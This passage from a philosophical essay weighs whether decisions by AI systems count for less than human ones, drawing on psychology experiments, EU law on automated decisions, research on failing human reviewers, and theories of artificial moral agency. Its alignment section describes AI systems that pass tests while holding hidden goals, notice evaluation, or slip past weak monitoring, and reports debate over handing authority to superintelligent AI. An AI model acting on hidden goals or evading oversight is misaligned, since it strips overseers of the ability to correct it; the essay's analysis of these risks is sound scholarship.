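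Bigman and Gray's results also give the reply some support. Participants thought the machines were less able to think and feel than the humans, and this statistically accounted for much of the difference in acceptability. Semler and Véliz also think a machine's lack of a mind matters morally. But the correlation does not show that seeing machines as mindless made them less acceptable, since people who dislike a machine may be less willing to credit it with a mind. When Bigman and Gray gave HealthComp an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions, participants did not find it significantly more acceptable. This was a weak test, because they still rated its capacity for feeling at only about 2 out of 5.

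The comparison with apologies supports some arguments for human decisions more than others. An apology is supposed to express the wrongdoer's own regret, and a criminal sentence may be supposed to express a community's condemnation. Nadia's diagnosis does not have to express anyone's attitude, so it would be harder to defend rating the AI system's diagnosis lower. Fabiana's dismissal is a less clear case. She may want to know that someone weighed her years of work against her colleague's, but she may care more about whether the choice was correct.

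### An experiment to separate the explanations

A useful experiment would vary the stated source of a text while keeping the text the same. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) describes a suitable basic design, in which people judge 100 texts labelled as human, labelled as AI or left unlabelled. Researchers could adapt it to medical diagnoses and explanations of criminal sentences. They would attribute the criminal sentences to an AI system, a judge who had listened to the defendant, or a judge who had signed a clerk's draft without reading it.

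Participants would also need to believe that the sources were equally reliable. Researchers could show them matching track records, then pay them for accurately predicting how often doctors would confirm each source's next diagnoses and how often appeal courts would uphold its next sentences. If participants still expected the AI system to do worse, the experiment could not separate a moral preference from a belief about accuracy.

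Once those predictions matched, the main explanations would lead to different results:

| Why people rate AI lower | AI system's diagnosis | AI system's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs about accuracy | Rated the same as a doctor's | Rated the same as either judge's |
| Prejudice against machines | Rated lower than a doctor's | Rated lower than either judge's |
| Wanting a person to consider the defendant | Rated the same as a doctor's | Rated as low as the inattentive judge's |

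The inattentive judge matters because most existing studies compare a machine with a person who seems to have done the job properly. If participants objected to her as much as to the AI system, they would be objecting to the lack of attention, as Susienka does. Whether Owen is owed that attention would still depend on Susienka's argument about a judge's duties. If participants accepted the inattentive judge and rejected only the machine, Susienka could not use their reaction to support her view, because on her account neither the judge nor the machine has given Owen recognition.

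## Human approval and final authority

Someone who rejects an AI judge may just want a person to have the last word, and may have no opinion about the moral value of the sentences the AI would hand down. A civil servant can know far more about housing than the minister she advises, and her proposals may be wiser than his, but he still makes the decision because voters can remove his government but not her. People don't usually conclude from this that her judgement has less moral value than his.

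A rule that puts people above AI systems can work in the same way and take different forms. It might require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect, let a person hear appeals afterwards, or give a person the power to change the system and switch it off. A good argument for one of these powers may be a poor argument for another.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions. For example, a bank in the EU can automate a loan decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law authorises it or if the applicant explicitly agrees. Where the bank relies on the contract or the applicant's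 agreement, the applicant can present their case, contest a refusal and ask for a person to intervene.

The word "solely" leaves room for evasion. A bank could have a loan officer click "confirm" on every refusal and then say that a human decided. European data protection authorities have said that such token involvement does not count. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole by ruling, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

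Lawmakers have since moved towards allowing more automation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most automated decisions that are not based on sensitive data, as long as people can find out about them, contest them and get a human to intervene.

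Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build "high-risk" AI systems, including many that banks, employers and courts use, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Another article requires organisations to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not generally require anyone to approve each decision. The main exception is identifying people at a distance by their faces or other biometric data, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

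The EU passed the Act in 2024 and set most of these duties to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, so a bank has to check the current timetable to know whether Article 14 binds it yet. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

The stated aim of Article 14 is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A legislator could vote for it while believing that a well-run AI system's decisions are just as valuable as a person's.

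### What a signature adds

Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, argues that a court should not enforce a decision unless it has a responsible human author, meaning someone who can own the result as their judgement and answer for it. He is writing about construction disputes in England but thinks the point applies more widely. His argument does not depend on accuracy, since he expects AI systems to become more accurate than many human decision-makers. An arbitrator's signature on an award shows that someone has undertaken to answer for the reasoning. This undertaking is more professional than financial, because arbitrators are rarely liable for damages if they get a case wrong.

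The American Arbitration Association offers an "AI Arbitrator" for construction disputes between two parties who agree to have the case decided on documents alone. The parties submit their claims and evidence and confirm that the system has summarised them correctly. The system then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and issues the award.

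Human approval puts an arbitrator's signature on each award, but Meliniotis worries that the signature may stop reflecting the arbitrator's own judgment. Like Dame Victoria Sharp, he thinks a summary can shape what a decision-maker notices. If AI drafts are usually plausible, a busy arbitrator has little reason to work through the dispute independently. He fears that arbitrators will go from writing awards to editing them, and then to merely issuing them.

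Whether a signature makes up for what an AI decision lacks therefore depends on what it lacks. If the problem is that nobody will answer for Elena's refusal, a signature can easily fix that. A director can answer for the refusal without having seen her file, much as a ship's captain answers for a collision that happened while she was asleep. But if Semler is right that moral action has a value of its own, the director's signature does not add that value to the refusal, because he did not make the decision. A signature alone also would not give a defendant like Owen the recognition that Susienka thinks he has a claim to.

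When someone who admits owing money through the English courts' online claims service asks for time to pay, an algorithm sets the instalments, and a party who objects can ask a judge to reconsider. On a strict reading of Meliniotis's view, the algorithm's order should not be enforceable, because no person has adopted it. That seems too demanding, since being able to ask a judge is probably enough for a debtor who owes £400.

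### Reviewers who miss mistakes

Many governments rely on human oversight to make their use of algorithms acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, as the GDPR does. Others emphasize that officials must keep their discretion, or require "meaningful" human involvement, as a Washington State law on facial recognition does. The policymakers often appealed to rights and dignity but rarely cited evidence that oversight protects them. Green concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies require.

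Later experiments support him. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists were free to ignore the suggestions, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced got about 80% of the images right when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell less, from 82% to 46%.

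People also override advice they should have followed, as the probation officers in Huq's article did. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. This is a problem for defenders of human approval, because the systems that organisations most want to use often outperform their staff.

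Green's second criticism is that oversight policies make bad systems look acceptable. An agency that could not defend a biased algorithm on its merits can adopt it anyway and point to the official who checks the results. If the official rarely catches errors, the policy may leave people affected by the algorithm worse off, since without it the agency would have had to defend the algorithm itself.

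The official's limited view makes this worse. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, gives the example of content moderators at social media companies. Software first flags posts that look suspicious and removes some of them without human review, so a moderator can correct only the mistakes that reach her. Clyde adds that if a company had enough staff to review every decision carefully enough to defend it as their own, it would not need the software. This goes too far, because checking an answer is sometimes much quicker than finding it. The mathematicians who checked the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, for example, did not have to invent it. But checking the bank's decision about Elena means reading her application and judging whether she will repay, which is most of the work of making the decision from scratch.

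### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to people in these jobs. The front of a car is built to crumple in a crash and protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system can end up protecting the technology and its makers by taking the blame for a failure she had little control over. The legal scholar Karen Yeung made a similar point about human overseers in a 2019 study for the Council of Europe.

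In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was only partly a crumple zone, because federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But they also criticised Uber for poor safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers. Uber had given her the job of watching a car that nearly always drove itself, and people are bad at staying alert in such jobs.

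If the loan officer must confirm each refusal but cannot see why the system recommended it, the approval rule could lead Elena to blame the officer instead of the people who chose the cut-off score. Clyde complains that reviewers are expected to take responsibility for decisions they have no power over. He would place that responsibility on the executives and engineers who run the system and design the review.

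### When approval is more than a formality

These failures suggest what a reviewer needs if her approval is to mean something:

- the evidence itself, and not only the system's summary of it
- enough time to reach a different conclusion
- enough knowledge to tell a good decision from a bad one
- the power to refuse, with no penalty for delay or for departing from the system
- some practice at deciding cases before she sees the recommendation

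An organisation can check whether its reviewers are paying attention by slipping in recommendations it knows are wrong. If loan officers approve 18 of 20 such recommendations, their approval gives little assurance that a recommendation is sound. Counting how often they overrule the system would be less informative, because a reviewer who never does so might be inattentive or might be checking an excellent system.

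Green proposes that governments address these questions before they adopt an algorithm. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. It would then have to publish this justification, and could go ahead only after the public had reviewed and approved it. If an algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, he says, an agency should not use it even with a human reviewer. Public approval for every algorithm would be slow, and voters may know little about error rates. But the public could reject the whole system, which a clerk reviewing individual cases cannot do.

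### Correcting mistakes

One reason to give people the last word is that somebody has to be able to correct mistakes. Another AI system could find many of them, for example by detecting that the bank refuses carers more often than their repayment records justify. It is harder for a machine to decide what the system should have been designed to do. If Camilla's software predicts sales but leaves out Fabiana's work training new staff, testing its predictions will not reveal the omission. The company has to decide what to value, and then change the software.

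This argument supports giving people authority over the system's aims and a way to receive complaints. It gives less support to having people approve each decision, because a manager who signs off dismissals one at a time may never notice what the software leaves out of every case.

### Power that answers to the public

A second, political reason is that people who use power over others should answer to them, and voters cannot remove an AI system from office. Estlund similarly argues that being right does not give anyone the authority to rule.

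*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose power even if AI systems never seize it. It holds that economies and states have served human interests because they could not run without people. A government that needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and staff its offices has to keep them reasonably content. If machines meet these needs better, the government loses much of its reason to keep them content. People would also have less influence through voting and consumer choice. Decision-makers who wanted to keep people involved would lose out to competitors who did not, and companies that profited from automation could use their wealth to influence politics and culture in its favour.

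This prediction about a whole society could be wrong, since wealthy countries look after many people who do no paid work, partly because those people vote. But if it is right, requiring a human signature would not help much. A state that needs people only to click "approve" does not depend on them as it does on workers and taxpayers, and it can easily replace anyone who refuses.

Democracies let unelected officials make many decisions. Central banks set interest rates, and judges decide appeals. This is acceptable partly because parliaments set the terms and can change them. A parliament could let an AI system set interest rates on the same basis. An arrangement that later voters could not reverse would be much more objectionable, because it would take from them a power that earlier voters had.

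### Uncertainty about alignment

The third reason is that developers cannot yet be sure their systems are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intend. The argument goes like this:

1. An AI system can behave well in tests and still have goals that its developers would reject.
2. If people can still correct or stop the system, the damage will probably be limited. If they cannot, it may be permanent.
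3. Keeping that ability costs relatively little if the system turns out to be aligned.
4. So people should keep it, at least until they can tell whether a system is aligned.

Recent evidence supports the first step. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings low. It had called the risk very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report lists reasons its assessment might be wrong, including that models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may realise they are being tested more often, than the company thinks.

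METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of this assessment in October. The best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the company's safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

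The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it, though the reviewers say the company removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. If the reviewers are right about why the risk is low, more capable models could raise it even if nothing else changes.

The review supports keeping the power to stop and retrain a system, but it also shows a limit of human approval. If experts with access to internal evidence cannot be confident of detecting misalignment, an official who reads one recommendation at a time is very unlikely to notice it. Restricting what a system can do, such as by blocking its access to bank accounts and power stations, may protect people better than asking someone to approve its outputs.

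The argument also applies mainly to capable agents that can act on their own in many settings. A program that scores loan applications can be unfair, but it will not resist being switched off. The third step is also open to challenge. If a system could prevent thousands of deaths a year, people it could have saved would die while it was held back for researchers to study its goals.

### Deferring without being worse

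A developer can also build human authority into how a system behaves. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a new version of the company's public description of how its models should act. One of its aims is for models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

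*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the oversight section in the new version of the Model Spec. Under that section, a model should actively support people's attempts to oversee it, correct it or shut it down. It should make its actions easy to follow, report signs that it or its oversight has gone wrong, and voice any disagreement with people's decisions. It should also not get around a restriction by having something else do what the model is not allowed to do.

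The Spec puts the user in charge without claiming that the model's judgement is poor or ranking it below the user's. It tells the model to consider what users would want if they thought longer. For example, the model can point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Even if the prediction is correct, the user decides whether to send the email.

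It is less clear that the arrangement makes AI answerable to the public. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. A company's staff therefore have the most authority. If the case for human control rests on democracy, it also matters who the human in charge is and who can remove them.

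### The cost of a less reliable overseer

An overseer who makes more mistakes than the system can increase the number of wrong decisions. Suppose Elena's bank hires a reviewer to check every loan decision, and the system is wrong in 5 cases out of 100. The reviewer corrects half of these mistakes, which leaves 2.5, but she also overturns 5% of the 95 correct decisions, which adds 4.75. The bank then makes 7.25 wrong decisions in every 100 instead of 5.

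Let *e* be the system's error rate, *d* the share of its wrong decisions that the reviewer overturns, and *o* the share of its correct decisions that she overturns. Her review reduces the number of mistakes only if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *o*.

If an AI system has an error rate of 5%, a human reviewer reduces errors only if she is more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one. At 1%, she must be more than 99 times as likely. Checking every decision therefore becomes harder to justify as systems improve.

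Appeals are different because people who think they were treated wrongly are more likely than others to have been. If 30 of every 100 applicants who appeal should have had their loans approved, a reviewer who hears only appeals needs to be just over twice as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a correct one, which is a much easier standard to meet. But as Huq pointed out, some of the people with the best cases will never appeal.

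Counting mistakes also treats them all as equally bad. A safety officer who shuts down a chemical plant ten times for no reason may be worth employing if she also prevents one explosion. So the arithmetic is a strong objection to requiring human approval for every routine decision, but a weaker one to giving someone an emergency stop. The arguments from correction, democracy and alignment are mostly arguments for the emergency stop and the power to change how the system works.

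### Choosing to give up decisions

People may also have good reasons to give up the final decision. Deciding which choices to leave to others is part of being in charge of your own life. If Nadia knows that the hospital's AI system is better at diagnosis than her doctor and asks the hospital to follow the system's diagnosis, a rule that preserved human control by making the doctor's opinion final would override her wishes.

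Nadia can do this because the illness is hers. Owen's sentence also concerns his victim and everyone in whose name the court punishes him, so his consent cannot settle who should decide it. The public would have to choose who makes decisions like that, and it could reasonably reserve some of them for people even if people make them less well. That would be a form of weighted priority, but the weight would come from the value of self-government and would not imply that a machine's decision is worth less.

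In late 2026 AI companies argued publicly about how far such choices should go. In October Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, told an audience at Harvard that the industry shared a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people held this view because they thought the change was inevitable, not because they thought it was good. He urged his listeners to reject the consensus. In November he published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), as his own opinion rather than the company's.

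A week later the dispute turned to Anthropic. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Axios reporter Mills (2026) wrote that some of the company's employees had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. As she describes their reasoning, once AI is plainly better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to let it take over would be irrational and perhaps wrong. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, which they argue people should use if statistics show they are safer.

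Mills also cited remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, he said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward, perhaps based on human values. An old company slide that came out in a lawsuit described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". But Mills also reported Amodei's view that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decided less well. A spokesperson told her that he had often argued for human control, and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

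Other executives had been defending human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported him as saying that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the issue to old arguments about autocracy, saying that a ruler's greater speed or efficiency is no reason to give up self-government. He also said Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. In a second article, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios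 reporting on AI and free will* (2026), Mills quoted his complaint that rivals repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report.

Most of those remarks are compatible with his denial. Someone can want AI to take over life-critical tasks and still oppose letting it govern. The economy in his essay is harder to reconcile with the denial, because deciding how to share out a society's resources looks much more like governing than like completing a task. But he presented it as one possibility, not a plan. Castro observed that his stated position resembles Altman's, so the two may disagree less in practice than they do in public.

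The distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but a task can become a way of governing if a system does it often enough. An AI system that sentences Owen has completed one task, but if it sentences every burglar in the country, it is effectively setting policy on burglary, even if a judge signs each sentence. Parliament could keep the right to change or abolish the system. But if no judge had worked out a sentence unaided for twenty years, the courts would have nobody experienced enough to take over once the system was abolished.

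## Whether the ranking would hold for artificial moral agents

Much of the case against letting an AI system dismiss Fabiana depends on the claim that AI systems are not moral agents. Suppose engineers built an AI system that was a moral agent, meaning that it understood moral reasons, acted for them and was responsible for what it did. Its decisions would be more than behaviour, and it could wrong Fabiana just as the assistant manager could. If its decisions still ranked below a person's, the reason would have to be something other than agency.

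Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, considers this case and also assumes that the system feels nothing. On her account, such a system could still be a moral agent, because she denies that moral agents have to be conscious.

### The Indifference thesis

She argues against Indifference, her name for the view that there is never a reason to prefer a conscious moral agent to a non-conscious one to make a moral decision. The view has some appeal. If two human doctors are equally competent and both are moral agents, a patient has no reason to mind which of them decides about her treatment. Someone who then insists on a human doctor over an equally good artificial one seems to prefer the human doctor just for being human.

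Semler thinks Indifference is true of some decisions but not others. In one of her examples, Mel's car has broken down and she wants to get home to her sick cat. The mechanic must decide whether to move her up the queue. Mel needs someone who can fix cars and will weigh her claim fairly against those of the other customers, and an artificial moral agent could do both. In another example, a commander must decide whether to send a soldier, Eleanor, on an operation that might kill her. An artificial commander would consider the same facts and be just as competent, but Semler thinks it matters in this case that the commander is human.

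### Agency without patiency

She explains the difference by two asymmetries between people and non-conscious moral agents. One, the moral status asymmetry, is that people are moral patients and these agents are not. Eleanor could not wrong the artificial commander, though it could wrong her. It would have to sacrifice itself to protect her from even a minor violation of her rights, because it would have no interests to weigh against hers. The army would not wrong it by reprogramming it, destroying it or punishing it for something it had not done.

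Philosophers have often assumed that there could be no such agent. Floridi and Sanders dismissed the idea as "utterly unrealistic", because they thought a moral agent that was not also a patient would have to be something that nothing could affect. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, suggest that AI might provide a counterexample. Their argument has three steps:

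1. A system without consciousness might still deliberate about right and wrong, for instance by combining ethical principles with what it learns in training. That might make it a moral agent in a limited sense.
2. To be a moral patient, a being must be able to register consciously that something has promoted or frustrated its interests.
3. So such a system could be a moral agent without being a moral patient.

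They think a being can be a moral patient without feeling pleasure or pain. Their example is an imagined "philosophical Vulcan", whose experiences are never pleasant or unpleasant but who is still aware when its interests are harmed. They explore the first step rather than defend it, and they think current AI systems lack even the basic agency of a bacterium.

Floridi and Sanders's objection does not seem decisive. A shell could destroy the artificial commander, so things can affect it, but whether the damage would matter morally for the commander's own sake depends on the second step. In that step, Semler assumes, without defending the claim, that moral status requires consciousness. Antill (2024) rejects this assumption in *Robots and reactive attitudes*, arguing that a sophisticated AI system could be a fitting object of love, and so of moral concern, without being conscious. If Antill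 is right, Eleanor could wrong her commander after all, and Semler would have to rely on her other asymmetry.

### What a non-conscious agent could not feel

The affective asymmetry is that people feel emotions, while these agents would have at most the thinking that goes with them. An artificial commander would know that grief is terrible for a soldier's parents and would treat this as a reason for care. But it would not share their grief, and it would not feel guilty if it sent the soldier to her death by mistake. Semler thinks this would limit the relationships people could have with it and the ways they could hold it responsible, but she does not claim that it would make its decisions worse.

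Close relationships need feelings on both sides. In Semler's example, Bert acts lovingly towards Ernie but does not care about him. If Ernie found out, he would conclude that the relationship had never been what he thought. Some users of Replika, a companion chatbot, say they love it while knowing that it feels nothing. Semler accepts that their love is sincere and may do them good, but compares it to a fan's attachment to a celebrity. She also argues that unequal moral status makes a relationship unequal. People have good relationships with children and animals despite this inequality, but not the kind they have with other adults.

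This argument is convincing for friends and partners, but most people who make decisions about us are neither. Semler says that a military unit depends on mutual respect and a shared feeling of being "in it together". But an officer who took over the unit yesterday and commands it from another continent may share very little with Eleanor. Few people would say that he is the wrong kind of being to give her orders. A bond between them may improve his decision, but it cannot be a requirement for him to make one.

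Semler separates being responsible from the ways others can hold someone responsible. Suppose a company spills oil into the sea because of how it is organised, and no individual is at fault. The philosophers Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that a company can do everything a guilty person does, including accepting fault, making amends and changing its ways. Semler agrees, and thinks an artificial moral agent could do the same. But she says people also want someone to feel bad about the spill. Compensation might be enough if the mechanic unfairly put Mel last, but Semler thinks a commander who recklessly sent Eleanor into battle without reinforcements should at least feel remorse.

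It is harder to see why this should affect who decides in the first place. Remorse comes after a decision, usually a bad one. If the two commanders are equally reliable, choosing the human means that someone will suffer remorse when things go wrong, which is a benefit only if such suffering is good in itself or comforts the victims. Gogoshin denies that it is good in itself. Semler offers a better answer when she remarks that the commander should feel the weight of the decision while making it, which is close to Susienka's view of what a judge owes a defendant. A commander who could not feel remorse probably could not feel that weight either.

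### Jurors and doctors

Semler would always prefer human jurors, even though artificial ones might be more impartial. A jury consists of the defendant's peers, and an artificial juror would share only moral agency with the defendant. It could not resent or forgive what the defendant did, and it could never be in the defendant's place. Semler draws here on the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who argue that in a democracy certain decisions should be made by someone subject to the same rule.

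That requirement is attractive, but courts do not apply it strictly to people. A 70-year-old woman can serve on the jury that tries a young man for refusing conscription, although no one will ever conscript her. She still lives under the rest of the law, so perhaps it is enough that she could be a defendant in some case. An artificial juror with no interests could not be a defendant in any meaningful sense.

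A further objection is that a jury is a group agent that feels nothing, yet people let it convict. Semler replies that its members are conscious, and each can feel responsible for their part in a wrong verdict. She adds that her view fits how people already treat companies, which she regards as non-conscious moral agents. Nobody asks a company to serve on a jury, and when something goes badly wrong, an executive often takes responsibility so that people have an individual to blame.

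Doctors fall in between. Semler thinks it may not matter whether a doctor is conscious for a single appointment or a screening test. But someone in treatment for years may reasonably want a doctor who feels how serious her illness is, even if the medical advice would be the same. Semler is also open to this depending on the patient. If Nadia cared only about competent and fair treatment, she might have no reason to avoid an artificial doctor, even for a long illness.

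Semler gives a reason to prefer people for certain decisions but leaves open whether anyone has a right to a human decision. In the case of Camilla's company, this reason looks fairly weak. If Fabiana has worked beside the assistant manager for ten years, she may want him to be the one who decides, and to find it hard. If he has never met her, he has little more of a relationship with her than an artificial moral agent would. In that case, Semler's objection to using today's AI system for the dismissal would mostly disappear once the system became a moral agent.

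### Obligations to one another

Susienka raises a similar doubt, saying that even a more capable AI that could bear the moral weight of a decision would lack "the relational obligations that we bear to one another".

It is not obvious that the ranking would hold for artificial moral agents. A moral agent has duties, and a court that appointed an artificial one as a judge could give it the same duties to Owen that a newly appointed human judge has. But Owen would owe nothing to a non-conscious judge, whereas he and a human judge have duties to each other, since he must not burgle her house and she must treat him justly. On this reading, Susienka's point follows from the asymmetry in moral status, and it would no longer hold if the AI were a moral patient.

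She could also mean that a particular person already has the duty to judge Owen and should not pass it on. That would remain true however sophisticated the AI became. But it would also be a reason not to pass the case to a human stranger with no right to hear it, so it does not imply that artificial agents rank below human ones.

### The charge of prejudice

Suppose the AI is also conscious, feels remorse, has interests that matter, and decides as well as any judge. Someone who still ranks its decisions lower because it is made of silicon, or because a company built it, seems guilty of something like speciesism, which means giving a being less moral weight just because of its species. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) argues that an AI with no morally relevant difference from human beings would deserve similar moral consideration. Neither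 being non-human nor being made by people would appreciably reduce what people owed it, and having made it would probably give them additional duties.

Some evidence suggests that people react to origin. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, showed participants photographs of people and told some of them that the person was an advanced humanoid robot. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants expected to feel less comfortable with the "robots" (5.67) than with the same people described as human (7.01). In a later study, participants rated a shop less favourably when they believed its assistant was a robot indistinguishable from a human. They also thought the robot had far less consciousness, empathy and soul, and a statistical analysis linked this to their seeing it as non-biological.

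De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people deny robots these qualities to protect the special place of their own species. But that study described the robots as indistinguishable from humans in every way, then gave details only of how they would look, move, talk and work, not of whether they would feel anything. Semler's non-conscious agents might fit the same description, so a participant who doubted that the robot was conscious need not have been prejudiced. In another of the studies, people who watched a professor argue that robots could have conscious minds were more comfortable with a robot shop assistant than people who heard the opposite case (5.11 against 3.88). This suggests that at least part of the aversion depends on beliefs about minds, which evidence could change. None of the studies covered moral decisions.

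### Loyalty to humanity

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a preference for human beings needed no further justification. In *The Human Prejudice*, a University of Oregon notice for a lecture he gave there, he said that critics who compare this preference to racism are making "an attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe". *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) sets out and defends his argument. Critics say that rationality or sentience should count instead of species. On Williams's argument, rationality has no importance to the universe either, but matters because it matters to us, and being human matters for the same reason.

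Williams tested this with a story about aliens who are wiser and better than people and want to rid them, painlessly, of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. He thought people could resist out of loyalty to their species, as a small nation might resist a powerful neighbour that wanted to absorb it. Peter Singer replied that people should reject "my tribe, right or wrong" and side with whoever is right, even if a fair judge concluded that humanity had to be eliminated.

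Even if Williams is right, his argument does not show that human decisions are worth more. Loyalty is a reason to give someone special care. A mother may save her own son before someone else's, but her loyalty does not make him a better judge or his verdicts more valuable. Loyalty to humanity could justify protecting people from an artificial judge that treated them badly, or keeping political power in human hands. But it gives Owen no reason to think that a just sentence from a conscious machine is worth less than the same sentence from a person.

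It is also unclear who counts as human. The philosopher Julian Savulescu imagines people discovering that half the population is made of silicon, not carbon. He expects that they would not much mind, and infers that species does not matter. Grau replies that Williams meant the everyday idea of humanity, not a biological category, and that this idea would include the silicon neighbours. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves little basis for ranking decisions by their origin, because a conscious AI that had lived among people for long enough might also belong to humanity in this sense.

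### Three cases

The reasons for preferring human deciders may favor different candidates when the deciders are unusual. Suppose a court could appoint a conscious AI, an intelligent alien with feelings like ours, or a man who understands morality but has never felt remorse, and that all three are equally accurate.

| Reason for the preference | Conscious AI | Intelligent alien | Man who feels no remorse |
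|---|---|---|---|
| Being human | Ranks lower | Ranks lower | Ranks with other humans |
| Being able to act for moral reasons and feel remorse | Ranks with humans | Ranks with humans | Ranks lower |
| Sharing a life and mutual duties with the defendant | Depends on its place in society | Ranks lower on arrival | Ranks with other humans in most respects |

The man without remorse is the hardest case for preferring humans simply because they are human. If we want a human judge so that someone feels the seriousness of prison, he offers Owen less than the alien does. Eggert's remark that no decent society would appoint psychopaths as judges suggests that many people already accept this. The man is also something of a problem for Semler, because courts do not test jurors for remorse. She can reply that he meets half of her test, since he is still a moral patient, whom others can wrong and punish.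 But where felt responsibility is what matters, she should prefer the conscious AI to him.

In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) discuss whose interests should take priority. If reason and emotional depth put people above other animals, an AI with more of both might rank above people. They find it "suspiciously self-serving" to say that humans are just above the only threshold that counts. Ranking judges by these capacities could have the same awkward consequence, placing a deeply sensitive machine above an ordinary magistrate. But a threshold is easier to defend for judges, because a defendant needs a judge who can take his sentence seriously, and one who agonized over it would not obviously serve him better.

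A preference for human judges based on relationships would count against the alien at first. It has the right feelings, but it owes nothing yet to Owen's community, and the community has no settled duties to it. A human judge from abroad is in a somewhat similar position, yet some small countries appoint foreign judges without much complaint. If a foreigner can form the necessary relationships by taking the job, an alien probably could too, and so could a conscious AI that lived under the same law as the people it judged.

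### What would change as AI changes

Once AI systems acted for moral reasons, the objections that their outputs are mere behaviour and that they cannot wrong anyone would no longer apply. The objections based on feeling would apply until AI systems became conscious, and people might not know when that had happened. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that there is no agreement on what consciousness is or how to test for it. Two courts that both accepted Semler's argument could therefore still disagree about whether the same machine was fit to sit on a jury.

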